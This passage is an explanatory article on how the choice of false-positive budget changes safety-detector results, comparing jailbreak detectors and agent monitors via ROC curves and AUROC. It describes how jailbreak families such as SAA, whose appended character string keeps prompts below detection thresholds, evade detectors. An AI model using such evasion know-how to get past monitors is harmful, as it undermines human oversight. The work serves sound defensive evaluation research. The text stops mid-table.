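# How the choice of false-positive budget changes safety-evaluation results, and how to report a range of budgets

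## What a false-positive budget is and how it produces a detection rate

A safety detector is a program that reads what an AI system receives or produces and scores how suspicious it is. Some detectors read a user's prompt before the model answers it. Others read the model's reply, or the record of messages and actions left by an AI agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools such as email or a web browser). Someone has to pick a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm on every item that scores above it.

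Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. A false-positive budget is the largest share of harmless items that the evaluator allows the detector to flag. The evaluator chooses the budget, sets the threshold to stay within it, and then measures the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that score above the threshold. A claim that a detector "catches 60% of attacks" is therefore incomplete without the budget.

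Medical researchers judge biological markers of disease in the same way. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (Meisner, Carone and colleagues, 2019) describes fixing the false-positive rate at a clinically acceptable level, finding the threshold that gives that rate, and measuring the share of sick people the marker identifies at that threshold. It calls the sick people cases and the healthy people controls. In safety evaluation, controls are the harmless examples on which an evaluator counts false positives.

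One practical reason to start from the harmless side is that whoever deploys an agent can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, as Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark of agent monitors uses a budget of 10%.

### Two rates and a threshold

Two fractions describe what a detector does at a given threshold:

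$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{attacks flagged}}{\text{all attacks}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{controls flagged}}{\text{all controls}}.$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is also called recall or the detection rate. The budget caps the false-positive rate (FPR). TPR is calculated only over attacks and FPR only over benign inputs, so neither depends on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common summary of classifier accuracy, because it does depend on that proportion, and misuse is much rarer in the real world than in a misuse benchmark.

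To turn a budget into a threshold, the evaluator runs the detector over a set of controls and looks at the top of the resulting list of scores. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big), \qquad \text{flag } x \text{ if } s(x) > \tau_\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the budget, $C$ is the set of controls, $s(x)$ is the score of item $x$, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile, the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of the controls do not exceed. A budget of 1% puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the control scores, and a budget of 5% puts it at the 95th. Setting the threshold does not use the attacks.

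The inequality is strict, so an item that scores exactly at the threshold is not flagged. The monitors of Pramod and colleagues, which rate suspicion from 1 to 10, do flag such an item. The choice of convention matters when many items share a score.

An evaluator can also choose a target detection rate first and then measure the false-positive rate. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) set each threshold at the fifth percentile of a set of harmful scores, aiming to catch about 95% of attacks, and then measured how many harmless requests the detector blocked.

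### One set of scores, two detection rates

Suppose a detector scores prompts between 0 and 1. The evaluator has 1,000 harmless control prompts and 200 attack prompts, and sorts the controls from highest to lowest score.

With 1,000 controls, a budget of 1% allows 10 false alarms. The evaluator sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest control score, say 0.92, so that ten controls score above it. A budget of 5% allows 50 false alarms, so the threshold drops to the fifty-first-highest control score, say 0.78. The evaluator then counts how many attacks score above each threshold.

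| Score | Controls | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.92 | 10 | 64 |
| Above 0.78, up to 0.92 | 40 | 78 |
| 0.78 or below | 950 | 58 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

At the 1% budget the detector flags 64 of the 200 attacks, a detection rate of 32%. At the 5% budget it flags another 78, for a total of 142, or 71%. The detector, the prompts and the scores are the same at both budgets. The detection rate rises only because 78 attacks score between the two thresholds. If only three attacks had scored there, the two rates would have been almost the same.

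Gaps of this size occur in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that uses a model's internal representations to identify jailbreaks (prompts that get the model past its safety training). On the chat model Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over twelve kinds of jailbreak was 12.5% at a 1% budget and 57.0% at a 5% budget.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the detector flags, not the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the 5% budget produces 192 alarms, of which 50, or about 26%, are false. That share depends on how common attacks are, and the test set has one attack for every five controls. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, a million prompts would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the detector would catch 710, and 999,000 harmless prompts, of which it would flag 49,950. More than 98% of the alarms would then be false, with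 the same threshold, detection rate and false-positive rate.

What a budget permits also depends on what counts as one item. Pramod and colleagues count a complete agent record as one item. Their monitors score several messages within each record, and a single alarm anywhere in a harmless record makes the whole record a false positive. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), which studies tampering with industrial sensor readings, counts each sampled instant separately, so a detector can catch part of an attack and miss the rest. A budget of 1% per message is far looser than a budget of 1% per record. If alarms were independent, the per-message budget would flag about 40% of harmless records that contain fifty messages.

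### The rate aimed at and the rate reached

In the invented example, exactly 1% of the controls score above 0.92 because the evaluator chose the threshold to produce that rate. The 1% is therefore not evidence about other harmless prompts. To get that evidence, an evaluator splits the controls into a calibration set, used to choose the threshold, and a separate set, used to check it. The nominal rate is the false-positive rate the evaluator aimed for, and the realized rate is the false-positive rate on the separate set. If 13 of another 1,000 controls scored above 0.92, the nominal rate would be 1% and the realized rate 1.3%.

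For the MTK result on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold using about 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users and checked it on 500 others from the same collection. For nominal false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, the measured rates were 1.4% and 5.4%. The gap between nominal and measured rates can be much larger when the harmless prompts come from a different source than the calibration set.

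*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows the routine at a larger scale. Karne ran seven monitors over 10,000 harmless first messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, or 100 messages. He then froze the thresholds and applied them to 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings. An evaluator who adjusts the threshold after seeing the attack scores can no longer claim that the budget was a constraint set beforehand.

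### All thresholds at once

Every threshold produces one pair of rates, called an operating point. The invented detector has an operating point at an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 32%, and another at 5% and 71%. Plotting the pairs for all possible thresholds, with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A false-positive budget is a point on the horizontal axis, and the height of the curve there is the TPR at that budget.

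With a finite number of controls, the curve is a staircase, because the false-positive rate changes only when the threshold passes another control's score. Blakely explains that a real threshold can therefore reach only the corners of the staircase, and reports the detection rate at the last corner within the budget. The detector's actual false-positive rate may therefore be lower than the budget.

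The most common summary of the curve is the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Both the curve and the area depend only on the order of the scores, as Meisner and colleagues note, so stretching or squeezing the scale changes neither. For the same reason, a false-positive budget can be used to compare detectors with different scales. A budget of flagging at most 1% of the controls can be applied to any detector, including one that rates prompts from 1 to 10, for which a threshold of 0.92 would be meaningless.

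The AUROC covers every budget from 0% to 100%, including those that no one would use. The invented example shows how loosely it constrains the detection rates at tight budgets. The example has 200,000 attack-control pairs, and the counts in the table are compatible with any AUROC from about 0.69 to about 0.98. Nearly all of that range depends on how the 58 lowest-scoring attacks rank against the 950 lowest-scoring controls, which doesn't affect the detection rate at any budget of 5% or less. Some researchers therefore use the partial AUROC, the area under the curve over a limited range of false-positive rates. It still averages over many thresholds, while a single budget yields one decision rule that someone could deploy.

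### Two meanings of "matched"

The word "matched" appears in this literature in two unrelated senses, sometimes within one sentence.

Matched controls are harmless examples that resemble the attacks in topic, form and length but lack the harmful part. They test whether a detector responds to the harm itself or to the subject matter around it. Schwarz used 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless member on the same topic and in a similar form. For instance, a request to adapt a malicious program for unauthorized use shares most of its vocabulary with a request to analyse it during an authorized incident response, but the two call for opposite decisions. For agents, Pramod and colleagues copied the opening of a harmful record and continued it with the agent refusing, so the two records differ only in what the agent does from that point on.

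Detectors are compared at a matched false-positive rate when each one's threshold is set so that it flags the same share of the same controls. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) match rates in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* because any monitor catches more by flagging more. They wanted to know whether monitors that read a model's internal activations find harmful prompts that the model itself fails to refuse. The model either refuses a prompt or does not, so it has a single operating point. Mishra and colleagues therefore adjusted each monitor's threshold until it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The model's refusals thus set the false-positive budget, which had a median of 4.5% of the harmless prompts.

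*NormDetect* (2026), a paper on recognizing machine-written web text, compares its detector with a rival, Fast-DetectGPT, at the same number of false positives. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times the rate it was calibrated for. With NormDetect's threshold adjusted so that it also flagged 21, the two detectors found 61.2% and 60.3% of the machine-written texts, a difference too small to show that either is better. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) uses a looser match, accepting any setting with a false-positive rate between 3% and 7%, so one detector can look better simply because its rate is closer to 7%.

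A comparison at a matched-control budget uses both ideas. The evaluator collects controls that resemble the attacks and holds every detector to the same false-positive rate on those controls. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) does this for detectors of watermarks, the statistical marks that some systems leave in generated text. Its controls are unmarked texts from the same prompts as the marked ones, and it sets the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of their scores. An evaluation can also use either part of this method alone. For example, Karne's seven monitors share a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chat messages, which resemble the harmful requests very little.

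### Which detector, and which attack

Evaluators use these detection rates to judge which detector is better or which attack is harder to detect. To compare detectors, they keep the attacks, the controls and the budget the same and set a separate threshold for each detector. To compare attacks, they keep the detector and its threshold the same and vary the attacks, usually by family. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method, such as translating the request into Zulu or adding a string of odd characters to the end. All families then face the same false-positive rate, and only the detection rate differs between them.

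The choice of budget can change which of two detectors ranks higher, and which of two attack families is detected more often. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% let the invented detector catch 78 more attacks, because 78 attacks scored between its two thresholds. Another detector could gain 10 or 120, and if the two ROC curves cross once between these budgets, the better detector at 1% is the worse one at 5%. The order of two attack families under a single detector can also reverse, since one may have most of its scores between the thresholds and the other hardly any. If one curve lies above the other at every false-positive rate, the order is the same at every budget and only the size of the lead changes.

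## Why two detectors can swap places when the budget changes

Two detectors swap places when one catches additional attacks faster than the other as the threshold falls. Each detector's rate depends on how widely its attack scores are spread, and a model with two bell curves gives the exact relationship.

### The two-normal model

A ROC curve follows from two distributions, the scores of the controls and the scores of the attacks. Hughes-Oliver (2018), in *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms*, gives the general form, which in the terms used here is

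$$\text{TPR} = 1 - F_{\text{attack}}\big(F_{\text{benign}}^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR})\big).$$

$F_{\text{benign}}(s)$ is the share of controls that score $s$ or less, and $F_{\text{attack}}(s)$ is the corresponding share of attacks. The inverse function turns a false-positive rate into the threshold that produces it, and the outer function turns that threshold into the share of attacks that score above it.

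Now suppose that both sets of scores follow normal distributions. The controls have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the attacks have mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. A threshold $t$ gives a false-positive rate of $\Phi((\mu_0 - t)/\sigma_0)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Let $z$ be the normal quantile of the false-positive rate, meaning the number for which $\Phi(z) = \text{FPR}$. It is about −2.33 at a 1% budget and −1.64 at 5%. The threshold is then $t = \mu_0 - \sigma_0 z$, and the share of attacks above it is

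$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - t}{\sigma_1}\right) = \Phi(a + bz), \qquad a = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_1}, \qquad b = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

The number $a$ is the gap between the two means, measured in attack standard deviations. The number $b$ is the benign standard deviation divided by the attack standard deviation, so it exceeds 1 when the attack scores vary less than the benign scores. A larger $b$ makes the detection rate more sensitive to the budget.

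If both axes show normal quantiles instead of rates, each ROC curve becomes a straight line with slope $b$. Two lines with different slopes meet exactly once. Setting $a_1 + b_1 z = a_2 + b_2 z$ gives the crossing point:

$$z = \frac{a_2 - a_1}{b_1 - b_2}, \qquad \text{FPR at the crossing} = \Phi(z).$$

Two detectors with the same $b$ have parallel lines and never swap.

In an invented example, detector A has $a = 2.5$ and $b = 1.2$, and detector B has $a = 1.7$ and $b = 0.8$. Their curves cross at $z = (1.7 - 2.5)/(1.2 - 0.8) = -2$, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 2.3%.

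| False-positive budget | Threshold, in benign standard deviations above the benign mean | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 11% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 39% | 44% |
| 2.3% | 2.00 | 54% | 54% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 70% | 65% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 83% | 75% |

At a budget of 0.1%, B catches almost twice as many attacks as A. At 5%, A leads by five percentage points.

The two detectors give attacks nearly the same average score, 2.08 benign standard deviations above the controls for A and 2.13 for B. B's attack scores are more spread out, with a spread of 1.25 compared with 0.83 for A. B therefore catches more attacks when the threshold is well above the average attack score, because its upper tail is longer. Its lower tail is longer too, so it misses more attacks than A when the threshold is well below the average. The detectors must swap places somewhere between these two thresholds.

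Raising the budget from 1% to 1.1% adds about 1.7 points to A's detection rate and 1.1 points to B's. The slope of a ROC curve at a threshold equals the density of attack scores there divided by the density of control scores, so a detector gains fastest where its attack scores are densest relative to its control scores.

In this model the AUROC is $\Phi\big(a/\sqrt{1 + b^2}\big)$, which is about 0.945 for A and 0.908 for B. Someone who compared only AUROCs would choose A, but would catch fewer attacks than with B at a budget of 1% or less.

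Real scores are rarely normal, but the formula still holds if some order-preserving transformation makes both sets of scores normal, because a ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. Hughes-Oliver gives the example of two skewed (lognormal) distributions, which have the same ROC curve as the two normal distributions produced by taking logarithms of the scores.

Curves of other shapes can also cross. Hughes-Oliver gives an example in which one algorithm has normal scores in both classes, the other has a skewed distribution for the positives, and their curves cross at a false-positive rate of 20%. She writes that crossing curves are more common in practice than curves where one dominates, though she gives no count. A crossing at 20% would not matter to an evaluator who never allows more than 5%. A crossing also doesn't matter if it occurs at a rate too small to measure. If detector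 A had $a = 3.3$ instead of 2.5, its curve would still cross B's, but at a false-positive rate of about 0.003%, and A would lead at every budget in the table.

### A detector that knows only some attacks

A different mechanism produces a curve that hardly rises at all. Suppose detector C recognizes a quarter of the attacks with certainty, scoring them above every control, and scores the other three quarters exactly as it scores controls. Its detection rate is

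$$\text{TPR} = 0.25 + 0.75 \times \text{FPR}.$$

C has an AUROC of 0.625, far below those of A and B. But at a false-positive budget of 0.1%, it catches 25.1% of attacks, while B catches 22% and A catches 11%. C catches only slightly more as the budget grows, reaching 25.8% at 1% and 28.8% at 5%. B overtakes C at a budget of about 0.15%, and A overtakes C at about 0.4%.

Loosening the budget helps C very little, because the attacks it misses have scores mixed evenly among those of the controls. Tightening the budget barely lowers its detection rate. A detector behaves this way when it responds to one feature that only some attacks have, such as a string of odd characters. It can have a low AUROC and still be the best available detector at a very strict threshold for attacks that have the feature.

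### Reversals among jailbreak detectors

Tehabsim and colleagues measured both patterns on four open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. They compared four detectors that use the model's internal signals with one that uses only the text.

The internal detectors work in different ways. MTK compares a new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. It finds which of them lie nearest to the new prompt at each layer of the model, and flags prompts with an unusual pattern. GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, the changes that training on it would make to the model's weights, with those of known unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures refusal-related signals in the model's hidden states. The linear probe is a simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activations for the same 1,600 prompts that MTK uses. The text-only baseline is windowed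 perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is according to a language model.

The table gives each detector's average detection rate over twelve attack families, at a nominal budget of 1% and then of 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% → 57.0% | 17.4% → 74.2% | 16.0% → 60.8% | 36.9% → 55.4% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% → 69.7% | 20.0% → 64.6% | 17.8% → 35.0% | 21.3% → 41.0% |
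| HiddenDetect | 7.9% → 48.8% | 1.2% → 8.5% | 0.8% → 9.4% | 26.8% → 52.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% → 70.5% | 41.6% → 68.3% | 28.6% → 50.6% | 18.8% → 40.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% → 25.2% | 16.0% → 23.3% | 12.3% → 21.3% | 8.5% → 12.1% |

On Llama-3, the linear probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK at a 1% false-positive budget, but at 5% MTK leads by six points. MTK also overtakes GradSafe. Both changes also occur on Mistral. On Llama-2, the probe stays first, but windowed perplexity falls from third place to last because its detection rate rises by only eight points, while MTK's and HiddenDetect's rise by more than forty. On Vicuna, all five detectors keep their order.

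Each of the four models gives ten pairs of detectors to compare, and six of the forty pairs reverse order between the two budgets. These reversals matter more than their number suggests because they change which detector ranks first on two of the models.

The windowed perplexity baseline on Llama-2 behaves much like detector C. Its AUROC is 0.574, barely above chance, but at a 1% budget it catches more attacks than MTK, which has an AUROC of 0.935. The perplexity baseline catches nearly every attack that contains improbable text but few written in fluent sentences.

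Tehabsim and colleagues warn that their table is not a ranking of detectors. They used their own port of GradSafe on every model except Llama-2, and an adaptation of HiddenDetect on every model. Those caveats don't affect the comparison of MTK with the linear probe, but two others do. First, the average gives every attack family the same weight, although the families range from 19 prompts to 500. Second, they ran MTK with the random seed configured in its public release, and the seed determines the reference bank, among other things. When they tried 50 seeds, the configured one gave the highest average AUROC on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. With a less favourable seed, MTK might not have been ahead at 5%.

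Unequal realized rates could produce a swap by themselves. On the 500 held-out harmless prompts, the rates were as follows.

| Model and detector | Realized FPR at nominal 1% | Realized FPR at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, MTK | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3, linear probe | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Mistral, MTK | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, linear probe | 0.8% | 2.8% |

On Llama-3 the two detectors had almost the same false-positive rate at each budget, so unequal rates do not explain the swap. The evidence for a swap is weaker on Mistral, where MTK flagged 24 of the 500 harmless prompts at the nominal 5% budget and the probe flagged only 14. The two-normal model allows a rough correction, using a straight line through the probe's two measured points on normal-quantile axes. At MTK's false-positive rate of 4.8%, this line puts the probe's detection rate at about 62%, compared with 60.8% for MTK. The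 detectors might therefore not swap places on Mistral if compared at equal realized false-positive rates. This correction is uncertain because the realized rates near 1% are based on three or four flagged prompts.

The same method locates the crossing on Llama-3. Lines through the nominal operating points have slopes of about 2.3 for MTK and 1.0 for the probe, and they meet at a false-positive rate near 3.8%, or near 2.6% if the realized rates are used instead. The two-normal curves fit closely, although an average over twelve attack families need not follow one. The nominal lines imply AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.934, and Tehabsim and colleagues report 0.962 and 0.938. Because the crossing falls between 1% and 5%, an evaluator who tested these detectors only at 1% would prefer the probe by a wide margin, and one who tested only at 5% would prefer MTK, though both could report their results correctly.

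### What the AUROC is good for

Because two detectors can swap places in this way, it is unclear whether a single number should summarize the whole curve. The usual choice is the AUROC, and researchers disagree about it partly because they use it for different purposes.

Some evaluations compare classifiers across data sets with different shares of positives. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, simulated 156 data scenarios that varied this share but kept the sample size and the relationships between variables the same.

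Li compared 18 metrics on five machine-learning models and a random guesser. The AUROC varied least as the share of positives changed, and its ranking of the models also changed least. Li attributes this to the AUROC's use of every threshold.

That result supports using the AUROC over metrics such as accuracy and precision, which change with the share of positives. It has little bearing on budgets, because a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate does not depend on the share of positives either. The paper's opening example predicts whether people who had been arrested would reoffend, and Li calculated every metric except the AUROC at a cutoff of 0.5. Models can have quite different false-positive rates at the same cutoff, so the example does not compare the AUROC with detection rates at a shared budget.

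Another argument for the AUROC is that it can be less noisy than other metrics. In *Resolving power*, Beam (2023) used simulations to test how well metrics separate two classifiers of similar quality when the test set is limited. The AUROC generally did this better than the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring items. The area under the precision-recall curve did better among strong classifiers looking for rare outcomes. A developer who compares many versions of one detector on a small test set has good reason to want a low-noise metric.

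Beam also explains why the AUROC is a poor guide to strict budgets. If a control scores just above an attack and a better detector reverses their order, the AUROC rises by one divided by the number of attack-control pairs, wherever in the ranking the correction happens. But only corrections among the highest scores can change what a detector catches at a 1% budget.

In *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022) use decision theory to argue against comparing classifiers by the area under the curve. A deployed classifier runs at one threshold, and its value depends on the gains and losses from its decisions at that threshold. Its performance at other thresholds is irrelevant, and so is an average over them. In their example, half the items are positive and a correct positive decision is worth four times a correct negative one. The two classifiers'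 curves cross, and the classifier with the larger area has the lower value. They add that if one curve lies wholly above another, its classifier must have the higher value.

Tehabsim and colleagues recount a related argument from security research. Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should report detection rates at low false-positive rates, because the AUROC averages over high rates that may have no practical use. For each of the invented detectors, A and B, less than 3% of the AUROC comes from false-positive rates of 5% or below.

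The jailbreak results give a small test of choosing a detector by AUROC. On three of the four models, the detector with the highest average AUROC also had the highest detection rate at the 5% budget. At 1%, this was true only on Llama-2. On Vicuna, HiddenDetect had the highest AUROC, but MTK caught more attacks at both budgets. Four models are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but choosing by AUROC failed more often at the stricter budget, as the theory predicts.

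The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. The AUROC is a reasonable measure of how well scores separate attacks from controls overall, which is useful before a budget is chosen. Once there is a budget, the evaluator needs to know what share of attacks each detector catches at that budget, which is the height of its curve there. The detector with the higher AUROC can be the wrong choice.

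### What partial AUROC repairs

The partial AUROC is a natural compromise. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, give the standard definition:

$$\text{pAUC}(p_1, p_2) = \int_{p_1}^{p_2} \text{ROC}(u)\, du,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the lowest and highest false-positive rates of interest. Dividing by $p_2 - p_1$ gives the average detection rate over the range. The measure discards the region that critics of the AUROC object to.

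Partial AUROC leaves the choice of range open, and that choice can change which detector scores higher. Over budgets from 0% to 5%, detector B has an average detection rate of about 52.1% and A about 51.5%. From 0% to 10%, A averages about 65% and B about 61%. B is slightly ahead over the first range even though A catches more attacks at every budget between 2.3% and 5%. An evaluator with a 5% budget who chose by partial AUROC from 0% to 5% would therefore pick B, which catches fewer attacks than A at 5%.

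Yang and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when a medical test must also reach a minimum detection rate. The usual method measures the area under each curve starting from the false-positive rate where the curve reaches that minimum. That area includes a rectangle below the minimum, which is wider for a curve that reaches the minimum at a lower false-positive rate. In one of their constructed examples, the wider rectangle gives a larger total area to the curve that performs worse within the acceptable region.

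Their alternative, the two-way partial AUC, counts only the area where the false-positive rate is below one bound and the detection rate is above another. With a false-positive rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of at least 50%, this area is about 0.0036 for A and 0.0029 for B. A therefore scores higher, although B has the higher ordinary partial AUROC from 0% to 5%. The new measure removes the unwanted rectangle but requires choosing a second bound. Both measures summarize a range of budgets without showing where in that range the detectors swap places.

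### Where the order holds

The choice of budget does not always affect which detector comes out ahead. If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, that detector leads at every budget. It also has the higher AUROC, the higher partial AUROC and, as Beam notes, the larger area under the precision-recall curve. In the two-normal model, two curves cross at most once, so a detector that leads at both 1% and 5% also leads at every budget in between. Measured curves can cross more than once, so leading at both budgets then only suggests a lead between them.

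*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, provides evidence of agreement. The researchers trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and disturbed its flights in nine ways, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and delayed observations. Eight detectors scored each time step for signs that conditions had changed. The researchers compared scores after the disturbance began with scores at the same time steps of an undisturbed flight, using 20 disturbed flights for each type of disturbance.

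They then picked the best detector for each type of disturbance twice, once by AUROC and once by the false-positive rate at a threshold that catches 95% of the disturbed steps. Both criteria gave the same detector for eight of the nine types. The exception was a disturbance that affected only one of the agent's actions, and neither of the detectors picked for it would be usable. The one with the best AUROC (0.636) had a false-positive rate of 87.6%, while the one with the lowest false-positive rate (76.4%) had an AUROC of 0.489.

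For five of the nine types, the agreement does not establish which detector is better at a budget of 1% or 5%, because the winner's false-positive rate at 95% detection ranged from 17% to 88%. For the other four, the winner reached 95% detection with an average false-positive rate of 0.6% or less. This separation is nearly complete, so a rival has almost no room to overtake the winner, even at a budget of 1%. The study also used only one simulated environment and one trained agent.

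Mittag and colleagues' results on detection speed show that a detector with a higher AUROC can be slower to raise an alarm when its threshold is stricter. When they exaggerated the spacecraft's movements, a detector that predicts the next state had the best AUROC, 0.927, but took an average of 297 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. A detector based on statistics of recent states had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. The slower detector's threshold was the highest score it had given to held-out normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. The comparison of speeds therefore reflects both how well the detectors rank the steps and how strict their thresholds are. At a shared false-positive rate, the slower detector's delay might have been much shorter.

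*Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audits intrusion detectors that build a graph of the processes, files and network connections on a computer and score each node. Its budget is the number of nodes an analyst examines over the whole test period, for example the 100 with the highest scores. This limits true and false alarms together, whereas a false-positive budget limits only the false ones. It can also be very strict, since 100 nodes is less than 0.03% of the 357,173 that a detector scored on one test computer.

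The audit's coverage curves show how many trained copies of a detector find every labelled attack campaign within a given number of nodes. The researchers compare these curves with attack detection precision, a summary score similar in role to the AUROC, which combines the share of campaigns found at different levels of precision. On the computer called CLEARSCOPE, the detector Kairos had a higher average summary score than Orthrus, 0.154 against 0.120. Within 100 nodes, however, 4 of 5 copies of Kairos found every campaign, against 10 of 10 copies of Orthrus. The difference in coverage is due to a single copy, and the intervals around the two summary scores overlap, so these results illustrate how the measures can rank detectors differently but don't prove a reversal.

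On another computer, THEIA, a detector called Velox outperformed Orthrus by such wide margins that the choice between summary and budget did not affect which looked better. Velox had an average summary score of 0.42, and Orthrus had 0.27. True detections made up 10% of Velox's top 100 nodes and 3% of Orthrus's. Velox needed an average of 443 nodes to reach every campaign, and Orthrus needed 15,377.

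Some published systems choose which saved version of a trained model to report by looking at its results on the test attacks. Moon and colleagues found that removing this advantage lowered average summary scores by 0.16 to 0.33, but Orthrus stayed ahead of Velox on one computer and behind it on the other. That stability does not extend to changes in the budget. Even a single trained model can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. One copy of Orthrus had a summary score of 0.501, well above the detector's average on any of the three main test computers, yet the last attack campaign to appear in its ranking did so at rank 6,754. An analyst who stopped at 100 nodes, or even 1,000, would have missed that campaign.

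## How the budget changes which attack looks strongest

At a fixed threshold, the attack family with the lowest detection rate looks strongest. But the family that looks strongest can change with the budget if one family's scores lie close together and another's are spread out.

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Family X has a mean score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Family Y has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

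| False-positive budget | Threshold | Family X detected | Family Y detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 2% | 2.05 | 30% | 35% |
| 3% | 1.88 | 88% | 41% |
| 5% | 1.64 | almost 100% | 49% |

At a 1% false-positive budget, attack family X evades the detector almost perfectly. At 5%, the detector catches nearly all of X but misses half of Y. X's scores all fall in a narrow band just below the 1% threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly catches nearly all of X. Detection of Y rises by a few points with each increase in the budget. Y becomes the stronger attack at a budget of about 2.1%, but AUROC doesn't show this reversal. It is 0.98 for X and 0.85 for Y, which makes X look easier to catch even at budgets below 2.1%, where it is harder.

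Tight clusters are likely when the prompts in a family are near-copies of one another, as they often are when a program generates them from one template.

### A jailbreak family that appears all at once

Simple adaptive attacks (SAA) are one example. Each prompt combines a harmful request with a template and ends with a string of characters. The 500 SAA prompts in Tehabsim and colleagues' comparison of jailbreak detectors share one underlying request and differ mainly in that final string.

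With its threshold set for a 5% budget on Llama-2, MTK had a realized false-positive rate of 5.4% and caught 57 of the 500 SAA prompts (11.4%). At a realized rate of 7.6%, it caught all 500. Both rates were measured on 500 harmless prompts, so the higher rate means 11 more false alarms and 443 more detections. SAA was the second-hardest of the twelve families to detect at the lower rate, after requests translated into Zulu (3.4% caught), but at the higher rate no family could be easier to detect.

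MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama-2 was 0.942. If attack and control scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would imply a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% false-positive budget. Tehabsim and colleagues make the same kind of comparison and attribute the shortfall to where the attack family's scores fall relative to the threshold and how tightly they cluster.

The change on Mistral was even larger. MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts at a 1% budget and 100% at a 5% budget. The average over all twelve families rose from 16.0% to 60.8%. At 5%, the hardest families on Mistral were AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates (10.8%), and DrAttack, which breaks a request into pieces (12.4%). Testing only at 5% instead of only at 1% would have moved SAA from at or near the top of a list of threats to the bottom.

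The Mistral figure, however, comes from a single random seed. Over 50 seeds, MTK's median detection rate for SAA at the 5% budget was 30.3%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%. The range was just as wide when the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only MTK's bank of reference prompts. The average AUROC changed relatively little between runs. Tight clustering of the scores explains this instability too, because a slight shift in the scores or the threshold puts the whole family above or below the threshold.

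Tehabsim and colleagues also replaced 200 of the reference bank's 1,600 prompts with prompts built like SAA, then reset the threshold for the same 5% budget. On Llama-3, SAA detection rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. These figures are averages over three reference banks. A ranking of attacks is therefore specific to the detector's configuration as well as to the budget.

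SAA's prompts repeat a single request, but varying the request barely changed the detection rates. The researchers built 850 SAA prompts with 850 different requests, and at the 5% budget MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 99.9% on Mistral. Without the final string of characters, it caught 93.5% on Llama-2 and 96.9% on Llama-3. On those two models, the string is the main reason the prompts stay below the threshold, whatever the request.

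### Misses that a larger budget can and cannot fix

The table shows what each detector caught of the original SAA family at nominal budgets of 1% and then 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
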